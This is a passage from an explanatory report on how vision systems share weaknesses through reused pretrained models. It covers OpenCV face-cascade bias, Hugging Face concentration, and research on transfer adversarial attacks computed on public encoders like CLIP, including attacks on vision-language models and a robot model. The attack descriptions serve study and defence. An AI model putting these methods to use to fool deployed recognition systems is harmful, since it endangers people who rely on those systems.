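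It is harder to prove that the detector caused one person's trouble. Robin Pocornie, a student at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, complained that Proctorio had not recognised her until she shone a lamp on her face. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti cheating software could be racist says human rights institute* (2022) reports that she had received the messages "face not found" and "room too dark". The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rejected her claim in October 2023. According to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023), the university had shown that she had no more login problems than other students, and the institute attributed her problems to her internet connection or her glasses. The institute added that the software could well lead to discrimination in another situation.

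Outsiders had little to check this against. The education minister told parliament, in an answer published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official gazette, that the university's finding of no discrimination relied on a confidential study by the software's maker. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws ran its own test after Proctorio refused to share its audit. PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023) reports that the software detected Black faces worst of all. Proctorio again replied that none of the pictures came from a webcam.

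Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, found that the software at one American university flagged darker-skinned students more often, especially women. They did not identify the detector as OpenCV's cascade, so their result cannot be treated as a measurement of that cascade.

### What users could do about it

The easiest option for a developer who knew about these weaknesses was to change the settings. OpenCV's program reports a face only where several overlapping windows pass, and the developer chooses how many. Requiring fewer windows, or scanning at more finely spaced sizes, finds more faces but also raises more false alarms. The thresholds inside the file stay the same, so these changes help only with faces that narrowly fail.

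Swapping one OpenCV file for another was nearly as easy, but Harvey's looks evaded all three frontal files in that test. Training a new cascade on different faces, as Proctorio says it did, changes the detector more but takes much more work. Proctorio concedes that OpenCV's default models "might have bias in them".

Developers could also add a second check. *Enhanced Facial Recognition Framework based on Skin Tone and False Alarm Rejection* (2017) uses skin colour to narrow the search, runs a Haar detector, and then tries to reject anything that is not a face. Antipona, Magsino and colleagues (2024), in *An Enhancement of Haar Cascade Algorithm Applied to Face Recognition*, added colour conversion and face filtering to a system meant for a security gate. Precision, the share of positive results that were correct, rose from 44% to 64%, while recall, the share of true cases found, fell from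 98.6% to 98.3%. These figures cover face matching as well as detection.

The pattern in those numbers is expected, because a filter that runs after the cascade can remove false alarms but cannot bring back a face that the cascade has already rejected. A filter that runs before the cascade can create new misses, for instance if its range of skin colours is too narrow. Recovering missed faces requires either a different detector that searches the whole picture independently or a person. When a student fails Proctorio's webcam test, for example, the program opens a chat with a support agent, which works as long as few students fail at the same time.

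All of these measures depended on each developer noticing the problem. *OpenCV 5 Is Here* (Gola and Singh, 2026) reports more than a million installations of the library a day, but OpenCV had no list of the products that used its face files and no way to contact their makers. When Satheesan published the FairFace results, the maker of another product with the same file would have had to read the news and realise that its own software was affected.

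### Retirement in OpenCV 5

OpenCV 5, released on 4 June 2026, moved the software that runs the old face files out of the main library and into contrib, an optional package of extra modules, but did not correct the files themselves. In slides presented the previous year, OpenCV (2025) had announced the move and told developers to use deep-learning detectors instead. The new documentation lists the cascade class among the extra modules.

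The detector still works after the move to an optional package. A developer who adds that package can load haarcascade_frontalface_default.xml with the same commands as before, and the detector will miss the same faces. Developers can also stay with the older series, in which OpenCV 4.13 still has the detector's class in a main module. Copies inside other products do not change.

Some projects no longer compiled under OpenCV 5 because it had moved the cascade class. Two of them were facedetect and facebl0r, plugins in frei0r, a free collection of video editing effects. *Use opencv2/xobjdetect.hpp for CascadeClassifier under OpenCV 5* (2026), a patch dated two days after the release, points both plugins to the class's new location. According to the patch, frei0r's own developers had not fixed the problem in version 3.1.3.

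The error exposed a dependency on OpenCV's code, which is easier to detect than a dependency on trained parameters. The patch let the plugins build again without changing how they find faces. A Python program would have installed without the error, since Python looks for the class only when the program reaches the line that uses it. Accord's transcription of the alt file would have kept working because it does not need OpenCV.

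Something similar had happened about a decade earlier, when OpenCV 3 dropped cascades based on HOG, a method that describes the directions of edges. Users found that their trained files had stopped working and asked on the OpenCV bug tracker whether this was a bug or intentional. Vadim Pisarevsky, who had worked on the original face files, replied that the removal was deliberate.

The number of people who still use the face cascade is uncertain, as is the number who ever did. Harvey says that security systems abandoned it between about 2013 and 2016, yet Proctorio was still defending its use of Haar features in 2023, and Antipona and colleagues proposed their system for a gate in 2024. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) mentions in passing that such methods "remain popular for face detection", but doesn't count users. OpenCV's main library now offers a small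 neural network called YuNet for the same job. YuNet is also distributed as a pretrained file, so developers who switch to it, as OpenCV advises, will share its weaknesses instead.

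## What vision systems share since deep networks

OpenCV's cascades were finished detectors, and a product that included one normally ran it unchanged. With deep networks, developers can download a published encoder, retrain some of it, convert it to another file format and include it in a product under a new name. Two such products may share millions of parameters but have no identical files.

### Forms of reuse

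If f is a system's encoder and g its final part, the system's answer to a picture x is

answer = g(f(x))

Developers share the most when they use a finished model, because f and g are both identical. Two copies give the same answer to the same picture, apart from small rounding differences if someone has converted the file.

A linear probe keeps f and replaces g. The developer leaves the encoder's parameters fixed and trains only a weighted sum of its features,

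score = w · f(x) + b

where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. A probe for bridge cracks and a probe for road signs have different values of w and b but the same f. Suppose the encoder produces the same features for a thin crack as for a wet streak. No probe can tell the two apart, however many labelled pictures its developer collects, because the encoder has already discarded the difference. Other weaknesses carry over less evenly. If someone alters a picture so that its features shift by δ, the score changes by w · δ, which may be large for the crack detector and close to zero for the sign reader.

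Partial fine-tuning trains part of the encoder along with the new final layer. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) describes it in terms of layers, the successive steps of a network. The developer copies all but the last of a pretrained network's N layers, adds a new final layer, and freezes the first F layers during training. If F = N − 1, the whole encoder stays fixed, as with a linear probe. If F is smaller, only the early layers stay identical, but any information they discard is still unavailable to every system built on them.

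In full fine-tuning F is zero, so any parameter can change, and the systems share only their architecture and starting parameters. But developers usually fine-tune in small steps on a modest number of images, so the parameters may not move far, and only a test can show whether a particular weakness has survived.

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student can have a different architecture and need not share any parameters with the teacher. It can still pick up the teacher's mistakes, because it learns to imitate the teacher's answers whether or not they are correct. Comparing the two networks' parameters would not reveal this connection.

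Models trained separately on the same data share the least, because they have only the images and labels in common. Each may still learn any errors in the labels and have weaknesses caused by the same gaps in the images.

This order reflects how much developers copy, not how strongly the resulting systems' failures correlate. Failures could correlate more strongly between two models distilled from the same teacher than between two systems fine-tuned for very different jobs.

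### The main shared families

ImageNet classifiers are networks trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a public collection with about 1.3 million training pictures. Few products need exactly those categories, so developers usually discard the network's final part and keep the rest as an encoder. ResNet is a common choice for servers and Google's MobileNet for phones. The timm library distributes many such encoders through its account on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that this account had 2.3% of all downloads on the site from 2020 to 2025.

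YOLO ("you only look once") detectors find and label all the objects in a picture in one pass, which makes them fast enough for video. Developers use them to count traffic or spot faulty parts on a production line. The company Ultralytics announced YOLO26 in September 2025. Several unconnected groups have released networks under the YOLO name, so two versions may have no parameters in common. Many do share training data, because the standard public versions learned from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled kinds of object.

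A face-recognition encoder turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, often 512, and a program compares two lists to judge whether the photographs show the same person. FaceNet and ArcFace are well-known examples, and the InsightFace project distributes trained versions of ArcFace. A recognition product also needs a face detector, so it can inherit weaknesses from two pretrained models.

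CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with captions. Its two encoders, one for pictures and one for text, produce similar features for a picture and a sentence that describes it. This lets a developer sort pictures into new categories just by writing the categories down. Google's SigLIP does the same job with a different training method, and SigLIP 2 followed in February 2025. CLIP and SigLIP also serve as the visual part of language models. The three largest of Google's 2025 Gemma 3 models use the same frozen SigLIP encoder, so a firm that builds on any of these three depends on SigLIP, possibly without knowing it. Attackers can exploit this kind of dependence by studying CLIP and then targeting the systems built from it.

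Meta's DINO encoders learn from images without labels or captions and suit tasks with few labelled examples, such as mapping forests from satellite images. For DINOv3, released in August 2025, Meta trained the largest encoder on about 1.7 billion images and distilled the smaller ones from it. Segment Anything, also from Meta, outlines an object that the user points to. People use it to cut objects out of photographs and to label training data for other models, so its errors can pass into systems that never run it. Segment Anything 3, released in November 2025, also accepts a short phrase and outlines everything that matches it.

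### What download counts measure

Longpre and colleagues analysed the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025, 2.2 billion downloads in all. Four of the nine authors worked at the company, and the study used its internal logs. Three vision repositories (a repository is the page and folder where a model's files sit) were among the ten with the most downloads:

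| Repository | What it contains | Share of all downloads |
|---|---|---|
| adetailer | YOLO detectors for faces, hands and people | 2.9% |
| yolo-world-mirror | Copies of a YOLO detector that takes text descriptions | 2.4% |
| clip-vit-large-patch14 | A large CLIP model | 2.1% |

No face-recognition encoder, DINO model or Segment Anything model appears by name in the top ten. But three of the ten are called fav_models, misc and dependencies, so the list does not show everything people were downloading.

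The first two repositories in the table belong to one unaffiliated user, Bingsu, who accounted for 5.3% of all downloads, not far below Google's 6.5%. Both serve ADetailer, an add-on for image-generation software that finds faces in generated pictures and repaints them. Much of the demand for the most popular vision files on the hub therefore came from people improving AI-generated portraits, and a flaw in those files would mostly spoil pictures. Some of the CLIP downloads also had nothing to do with recognising images, because Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator from 2022, uses the text half of this CLIP model to interpret prompts.

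The published shares put the HHI for individual models at no more than about 0.01, so usage is at least as spread out as it would be across about a hundred models with equal shares. The squared shares of the top ten add up to 0.0033, and the rest can add at most about 0.0067 because none of them had more than 0.8%. This estimate mixes text, speech and image models, and it counts every fine-tuned copy as a separate model.

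The HHI for vision alone can only be estimated roughly, because the download shares come from different samples. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues labelled by hand, image encoders and classifiers had 14.8% of downloads in 2023, 12.5% in 2024 and 6.6% in 2025. If such models made up 15% of all downloads, the three repositories in the table alone would give vision an HHI of at least 0.08. At 10%, that minimum would be 0.19, just above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Still, vision looks much more concentrated than the hub as a whole.

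Downloads across the hub as a whole became less concentrated, then began to concentrate again. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads, and the HHI in 2021 was between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on whether it is calculated by developer or by country. The HHI then fell sharply as individuals and online communities published their own models, and rose again in 2025 with the success of Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek and Qwen. These two are best known for language models, so the rise may not apply to vision.

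Automatic downloads inflate these counts, as they do OpenCV's. The study's example is vLLM, a program for running language models, which downloaded the old model OPT-125M every time its developers ran their tests. To limit this, the researchers counted each user at most once a day per model and ignored downloads of any model more than a year old. The age limit suits vision poorly because encoders stay in use so long. It excludes nearly everyone who has downloaded CLIP in recent years, including those who built products with it.

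A download count can also greatly understate a model's use. A company may download an encoder once and install it on a million phones. Converted copies also hide some use of the original. One of the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025 was a smaller CLIP model that someone had converted to the ONNX file format and republished. Its downloads count toward the copy unless researchers credit them to the original.

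*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses family trees to connect such copies, linking 1.86 million Hugging Face models to the models they were derived from. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most direct descendants. The most downloaded model, by Hugging Face's own count, was Falconsai's nsfw_image_detection, which recognises explicit pictures and is probably popular for content moderation. Falconsai made it by fine-tuning a Google encoder trained on ImageNet. Any site that moderates pictures with this model therefore depends on at least two other developers, Falconsai and Google.

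The trees depend on what uploaders declare. Only 67% of models had a model card, the page that describes a model and its limits. A derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards that mentioned automatic generation. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but less than 40% in 2025. Without knowing the training data, outsiders cannot tell whether two separately trained models learned from the same pictures.

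Laufer and colleagues also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. They compared descriptive tags, such as licence, language and task, rather than parameters or errors, so the result doesn't show whether the models' failures correlate and can't be used to estimate r.

### Models found inside Android apps

Inspecting products themselves is a more direct way to learn what they share. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, collected 62,822 Android apps from Google Play in categories that involve images, such as photography, social media and shopping. They unpacked the apps and searched for models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for running networks on phones. They found 267 working models in 101 apps. All but 12 were convolutional networks, the usual type for images at the time.

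They then compared the models with one another, layer by layer:

structural similarity = 2 × L_match / L_total

L_match is the length of the longest sequence of layers that two models share, and L_total is their combined number of layers. Two models with the same layout score 1. For pairs that scored at least 0.8, the researchers also compared parameters by measuring the longest unbroken run of layers with identical values.

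Of the 267 models, 234 had a layout at least 80% similar to that of another model in the collection, and 213 of those had the same parameters as another model. Most of this overlap was copying, since 182 models came unchanged from Google's Mobile Vision framework, a ready-made kit for developers.

The researchers compared the other 85 models with 91 public pretrained models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's model site. In 43 of the 85 (51%), the layout was more than 80% similar to a public model's, and 21 of those 43 resembled MobileNet. The paper's introduction and conclusion give 61% instead, but that seems to be the share of models that resembled a model in another app (52 of 85). The 51% from the detailed results is therefore safer to use.

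A similar layout does not prove reuse, because anyone can train a MobileNet from scratch. Matching parameters are better evidence. All 43 models had some layers identical to the public model's, but only six were more than 95% identical, as expected if the encoder was frozen and only the final part replaced.

To test attacks, the researchers chose models from ten apps, all fine-tuned from MobileNet, and found ten pictures on the internet for each. They altered the pictures with 11 standard methods, using only a public model, and gave them to the app's model. An attempt succeeded if the app's model got the picture wrong and people could not see the alteration. Attempts succeeded 23% of the time when the researchers used the public model most similar to the app's, compared with 7% when they picked a public model at random. With the random pick, no attempt succeeded against six of the ten apps.

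Success depended heavily on how much the developer had changed:

| Model's task | Parameters identical to the public model | Success, matching model | Success, random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 98% | 57% | 31% |
| Pokémon characters | 97% | 45% | 20% |
| Types of scene | 81% | 28% | 2% |
| Plants | 75% | 27% | 15% |
| Road conditions | 45% | 7% | 0% |
| Spoiled fruit | 30% | 4% | 0% |

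Across all ten models, the correlation between similarity and attack success was 0.93. Without the two nearly unchanged models, it was still about 0.84. But the test was small, with only ten models and a hundred pictures, and a model that is easy to fool for other reasons would also raise the numbers. The skin cancer model, for example, got 31% wrong even when the attack came from a random public model.

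Huang and Chen repeated the survey in 2022 with 63,112 apps and a stronger attack. Both had worked on the first study, so this was not an independent replication. They found many more models, 1,345 in 394 apps, but 1,120 of them were unchanged Mobile Vision files. Of the 114 apps that used any other model, 53 contained models fine-tuned from public ones.

They fooled 38 of the 53 apps. They took the public model each app was built on, fine-tuned it the way they inferred the developer had, and used the result to compute the altered pictures. A skin cancer app misclassified 47 of 50 altered pictures of melanoma, although its developer had retrained every layer of the encoder. An app that reads traffic signs misread 38 of 50 stop signs. Attacks on some of the other 15 apps failed for practical reasons, such as a missing list of categories or too few pictures of a rare disease for the attackers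 to train on. The result weakens the interpretation of the first study that thorough fine-tuning makes a model safe. Fine-tuning protected against an attack on the original public model, but much less against an attacker who imitated the fine-tuning.

Concentration also looks very different in these app surveys than in the download counts. If Mobile Vision counts as one supplier, it supplied 68% of the models in the first survey and 83% in the second. That share alone puts the HHI at no less than 0.46 and 0.69, respectively. These figures overstate the technical overlap, because the framework has separate models for faces, barcodes and text. They also give an app with ten users the same weight as one with ten million. The surveys cover apps from several years ago, and Google has since replaced Mobile Vision with ML Kit. Still, a study of Hugging Face would mostly miss Mobile Vision, because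 developers got it directly from Google.

### The hub and its sale to Nvidia

Vision systems also share the sites that distribute models. Hugging Face had over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), which described the site as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. By September 2026 it had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets, 18 million users and 200,000 client companies, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He gave these figures in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (3 September 2026), which announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the site for $12.93 billion.

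Dependence on a hub is different from dependence on a model. If Hugging Face went offline, developers everywhere would be unable to download models from it, and systems that fetch their model at each start might not start, but a phone with the model already installed would keep working. Sharing a hub does not make unrelated models' recognition errors more correlated. A hub's size matters because an outage can interrupt the supply of models to many users, and an attacker could use the hub to distribute a tampered model widely. The owner can also remove models, change the terms of access or decide which models appear first in a search.

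Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue of $150 million and attributes much of the site's popularity to its neutrality between hardware makers. Huang promised to preserve this neutrality by letting developers keep their choice of models, software, cloud services and chips, accepting open models "from every model builder", and not requiring Nvidia's hardware. However, Nvidia is not a neutral party, because it would be distributing its competitors' models next to its own. Huang describes it as the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models.

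Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the US Justice Department wants to know whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. The report relies on two unnamed sources, and the department declined to comment.

The promises also came from Jensen Huang, who left his post ten weeks later, on 12 November. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, responded by reaffirming his commitment to open-source AI, as Le Monde Informatique reported in *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and he resumed the job on 1 December. The sale has not closed. As of 4 December, the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according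 to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

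## Attacks computed on a public model that work on systems built from it

A company that builds on a public encoder usually keeps the finished product's parameters secret, and it may notice an outsider submitting the hundreds of thousands of test pictures that McCoyd and Wagner's search needed. But anyone can download the same encoder and study it in private.

A transfer attack takes advantage of this. The attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate, a model whose parameters are available, and then uses it against the target, the model inside the product. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far the attacker may change any value in the picture:

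|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here xᵢ is a colour value in the original picture and x′ᵢ is the corresponding value in the altered one. Image files usually store colour values from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8, about 3% of the range.

### Why the encoder is enough

Small changes to a picture can have a large effect because it has so many values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose that changing any one of them by ε moves a feature up or down by the same tiny amount, a. If every value changes by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the feature typically moves by about a√150,528, or 388a. An attacker who knows the encoder's parameters can calculate the direction for each value that makes the effects add up, so the feature moves by 150,528a, which is 388 times as far. Real encoders are less regular than this,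 but the same reasoning explains why a calculated change can do harm at a size where random noise is mostly harmless.

The attacker still does not know how the product uses the features. Imagine an encoder with only two features and three companies that have each trained a linear probe on it to inspect walls. A score above zero means "yes". The original photograph has the features (3, 1), and the attacker alters it so that they become (1, 2):

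| Probe | Weights | Constant | Score, original | Score, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks | 1, −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Rust | 2, 1 | −5 | 2 | −1 |
| Graffiti | 1, 2 | −4 | 1 | 1 |

Two of the three answers change, although the attacker knew none of the weights. The graffiti score stays the same because shifting the features by (−2, 1) changes it by 1 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = 0. The attacker therefore cannot be sure of fooling any particular system, but a large enough shift in the features is likely to fool many of them.

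### Deep face detectors

Attacks transfer most easily when products share a finished model, because the model used to compute the attack is then identical to the target. Yang, Wiliem and colleagues attacked HR, one of the best face detectors of the time, in *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks* (2018). They describe their work as the first attack on a deep face detector, as earlier attacks had targeted Viola–Jones. Changing colour values by up to 20 out of 255 reduced the share of faces that HR found from 95.7% to about 5% on a standard test set of 5,171 faces.

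Hiding a face from the face detector HR is in one way harder than hiding it from a cascade. A cascade rejects a window that fails any one stage, so an attacker needs to fool only one stage. HR combines 25 detectors for faces of different sizes, and the attacker has to fool all of them. Crowds are also a problem, because the change that hides one face can spoil the change that hides its neighbour. In artificial pictures, an older method that altered the whole picture at once always hid a single face, but it hid only 18% of faces when 81 were packed closely together. On the standard test set, it left 44% of faces detectable. Yang and colleagues instead computed a separate change for each face and kept only the part near that face.

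MTCNN, another popular detector, is a cascade of three small neural networks. *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (2019) notes that the most popular public version of FaceNet used MTCNN, so a developer who copied that project would also have got the detector. The attack used black-and-white patterns from an ordinary printer, stuck to a person's cheeks or to a medical mask. It targeted only the first of the three networks, since a face rejected there never reaches the other two. The researchers filmed the patterns at three distances and report that the patterns could defeat the detector in the real world. However, the patterns transferred poorly to people whose pictures the researchers had not used in making them. Someone could therefore use such a pattern to hide from many cameras that run MTCNN, but could not usefully hand it out to others.

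Both attacks assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the detector, which any attacker can have if the detector is an unmodified public model. Neither study tested whether its attack worked on a different detector.

### One surrogate against more than 20 systems

In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) attacked more than 20 systems built by adding parts to CLIP, counting versions of different sizes. They computed the attacks using only public CLIP encoders and assumed that the attacker could neither inspect the targets nor send them test pictures. The systems covered four tasks: segmentation (labelling every pixel), object detection, writing captions and answering questions about pictures.

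CLIP encoders divide a picture into patches and produce a list of features for each patch at every layer. The attack looks for the change that minimises

L = Σ_l Σ_p cos(f_{l,p}, f′_{l,p})

where f_{l,p} and f′_{l,p} are the features of patch p at layer l in the original and altered pictures. The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because CLIP itself compares pictures with text by direction, so turning the features should damage their meaning more than stretching them.

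The sum covers every patch because the attacker does not know which part of the image will affect the target system's output, and every layer because some systems use features from the middle of the encoder instead of the end. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the researchers had to magnify the changes 30 times to show them in print.

They ran the attack with two surrogates of different designs. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which relates all the patches of a picture to one another, and ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network. Some of the results, with higher scores meaning better performance, were:

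| System | Its encoder | Task | Unaltered pictures | ViT-B/16 surrogate | ConvNeXt-L surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | ViT-B | Segmentation | 54.07 | 6.13 | 30.81 |
| FC-CLIP | ConvNeXt-L | Segmentation | 56.99 | 24.80 | 0.93 |
| ZegFormer | ViT-B | Segmentation | 41.27 | 9.05 | 7.64 |
| CapDec | ResNet | Captions | 92.4 | 40.6 | 29.7 |
| LLaVA | ViT-L | Questions | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

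SAN and FC-CLIP performed far worse under attacks computed on the surrogate that matched their own encoder. But attacks also worked without a match, and ZegFormer and all the object detectors built on ViT-B/16 did slightly worse when the surrogate had the other design. The captioning and question-answering systems also lost accuracy, although neither surrogate matched any of their encoders.

The damage also depended on how much a system relied on CLIP. The object detectors had trained on 48 classes and could detect another 17 only through what CLIP had learned about pictures and words. The best attack cut their performance to an average of 29% of normal on the classes they had trained on and 14% on the others. Question-answering systems kept 67% of their normal performance. Hu and colleagues suggest that these systems often guess from the wording of the question, as a person might when asked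 "What colour is the banana?"

The choice of attack method mattered as much as the choice of surrogate. With the same ViT-B/16 surrogate and budget, two older methods left SAN's score at 34.34 and 49.06, compared with 6.13 for the newer method. A system that withstands one transfer attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a better one.

### Why classifiers made weaker surrogates

All the targets descended from CLIP, so the main results cannot show how much of the transfer came from that shared origin. A smaller experiment gives some indication. Hu and colleagues replaced the CLIP surrogates with encoders of the same design that had only learned to sort ImageNet pictures into categories:

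| Target | Unaltered pictures | CLIP surrogate | ImageNet surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Seg (ViT-B), attacked with ViT-B | 46.17 | 4.23 | 24.44 |
| FC-CLIP (ConvNeXt-L), attacked with ConvNeXt-L | 63.22 | 0.62 | 40.40 |

Sharing the same design is clearly not enough for an attack to transfer. A likely reason is that a classifier needs only the features that separate its own categories, whereas CLIP learns features that fit all kinds of captions, and the downstream systems inherit CLIP's features. The CLIP encoders were also trained on different and more varied data, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the data from that of the training method.

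A third kind of surrogate, a ConvNeXt-L that started as CLIP and was then trained further on ImageNet categories, worked about as well as the original CLIP encoder. FC-CLIP scored 1.56 under attacks computed on it. Learning to classify therefore does not ruin an encoder as a surrogate if it began as CLIP, which suggests that the shared starting point matters. But attacks computed on the surrogate trained only on ImageNet still cut CAT-Seg's score by almost half, so some of the vulnerability is common to networks that do not share pretraining.

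### One change for every picture

Hu and colleagues computed a new change for each picture. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, had earlier tried to find a single change that would work on any picture in any system built on a given encoder. Their attack, AdvEncoder, is designed for an attacker who has the encoder but doesn't know which pictures it was trained on or what task it is now used for. The attacker trains a small network to produce a pattern that pushes the features of many pictures away from their normal positions.

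Tests of the attack used small encoders trained in 14 different ways, with two sets of training pictures and four classification tasks, including reading traffic signs. A faint pattern over the whole picture, with a budget of 10/255, succeeded 76% of the time on average. A visible patch covering 3% of the picture succeeded 91% of the time.

In two of the four tasks, a 90% error rate is close to total failure, because there are ten equally common categories and a system that gives the same answer for every picture is still right one time in ten.

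The study names two training methods, MoCo and SimCLR, as more resistant, but its table supports this only in part. The claim holds for encoders trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Among encoders trained on ImageNet, both methods were about average against the faint pattern. SupCon produced the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 encoder (88%) but the least vulnerable ImageNet encoder (67%), so a developer could not use these results to pick a safe training method.

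### Full and partial fine-tuning

AdvEncoder still worked when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned all of one encoder's parameters. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) examined fine-tuning more systematically. The attacker has the original encoder and the picture to be altered, but does not know the fine-tuned system's parameters. The attack finds the encoder layers whose features are easiest to disturb and concentrates on those. The budget was again 10/255.

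They started from three encoders. AugReg had learned from labelled pictures, MAE from filling in hidden parts of pictures, and DINO from comparing different views of the same unlabelled picture. They adapted each to ten tasks in three ways: by full fine-tuning and by two partial methods, LoRA and AdaptFormer, which leave the original parameters alone and train small additions to them. The attack's average success rates were:

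| Encoder | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 96.4% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| MAE | 94.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| DINO | 88.1% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Average | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |

These rates are slightly too high because they include pictures the system would have misclassified without the attack. Zheng and colleagues conclude that partial fine-tuning leaves systems more vulnerable, but nearly all of the difference in the averages comes from DINO. With AugReg, the fully fine-tuned systems were slightly more vulnerable.

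Full fine-tuning made the attack much less successful in one case, photographs of house numbers. There, the attack on the DINO encoder succeeded 37% of the time after full fine-tuning, compared with 78% after LoRA and 90% after AdaptFormer. House numbers look very different from the everyday objects in ImageNet, so full fine-tuning probably had to change the encoder more than in the other tasks.

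Fine-tuning also protected better against an older, weaker attack that applies the same change to every picture. This attack succeeded 51% of the time after full fine-tuning and 63% and 67% after the two partial methods. A developer who tested only against it would have overestimated how much fine-tuning protects.

The new attack also worked on tasks other than classification. A segmentation system's score fell from 48.1 to 15.5. An object detector's score fell less, from 51.5 to 35.6, but in that test the researchers altered only one corner of each picture.

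### Choosing the wrong answer

All of these attacks aim only for a wrong answer. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to control which wrong answer the system gave, without knowing its task. The attacker chooses a picture, such as one of a sheep, and trains a network to alter other pictures so that their features match the sheep's. A downstream system should then give all the altered pictures the same answer it gives the sheep picture.

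The researchers tested this on ten small encoders trained on CIFAR-10. In each test, the attacker trained on one of three image datasets, and the downstream system classified images from the same dataset or another. Average success ranged from 61% to 100%, and was lowest when the attacker had trained on CIFAR-10's tiny images and the system classified animal photographs. On a CLIP encoder, the same method's success ranged from 68% to 100%. The paper gives no numerical perturbation budget, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of the other attacks.

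Fine-tuning offered little protection here either. Across six fine-tuned encoders, the average attack success rate was between 84% and 100%. Lei and colleagues explain that fine-tuning hardly changes an encoder that is already well trained. The tasks were close to what the encoders had learned, so this explanation may not hold for medical scans or satellite images.

Attack success rates varied much more when the surrogate and the target were trained with different methods. With an encoder trained with SwAV as the surrogate, success rates against the other encoders ranged from 4% to 93%. The study's 61% average for SwAV includes the attack on SwAV itself; excluding that attack, the average is 56%.

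When the researchers used one fixed change for all pictures, the average success rate for producing a specific answer fell from nearly 100% to 35%, 76% and 9% in the three collections. An attacker who wants a specific answer therefore usually needs to process each picture separately, which is possible with uploaded files but difficult with a live camera.

### Pools of surrogates and distant relatives

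An attacker may not know which version of CLIP a product uses. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, dealt with this by computing one change on many CLIP encoders together. At each step, their method concentrates on the encoders that the change does not yet fool. They then applied the result to every test picture, with a budget of 12/255, and measured the share of normal performance that nine other CLIP encoders lost in classification:

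| Surrogates in the pool | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

The first 16 surrogates produced most of the gain, and the computation with that pool took 2.3 days on one graphics processor. The invented example of thirty equally popular models, none worth attacking alone, assumed that an attacker has to work separately to find each model's weakness. Huang and colleagues show that, for relatives of CLIP, one fairly small computation can produce an attack that works on many models, which limits what a buyer gains by choosing a different CLIP encoder.

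The change also affected four models that combine an image encoder with a language model, but less consistently, with performance losses from 4% to 67% depending on the model and the test. A firm that builds on such a model may have trouble hardening the encoder. *Dithering Defense* (2026) points out that the usual method, training on adversarial examples, would mean retraining all of PaliGemma, which keeps its SigLIP encoder frozen.

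Attacks can also carry over to a newer version of the same model. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) computed a change on Segment Anything 3 and applied it to version 3.1 without adjustment. The newer version's accuracy fell as well, so updating did not remove the weakness.

Attacks transfer less well between encoders from different families, and they can work better in one direction than the other. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked programs that spot AI-generated pictures, each built on a frozen encoder. Attacks computed on other encoders succeeded 8 to 10% of the time against programs built on DINOv2. Attacks computed on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time against programs built on CLIP and 28% against those built on Swin, another transformer.

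*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) studied a longer line of descent. OpenVLA, which turns camera pictures and written instructions into robot movements, descends from a public image-and-language model called Prismatic. The researchers computed patches on three surrogates and measured how often the robot still completed its task, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

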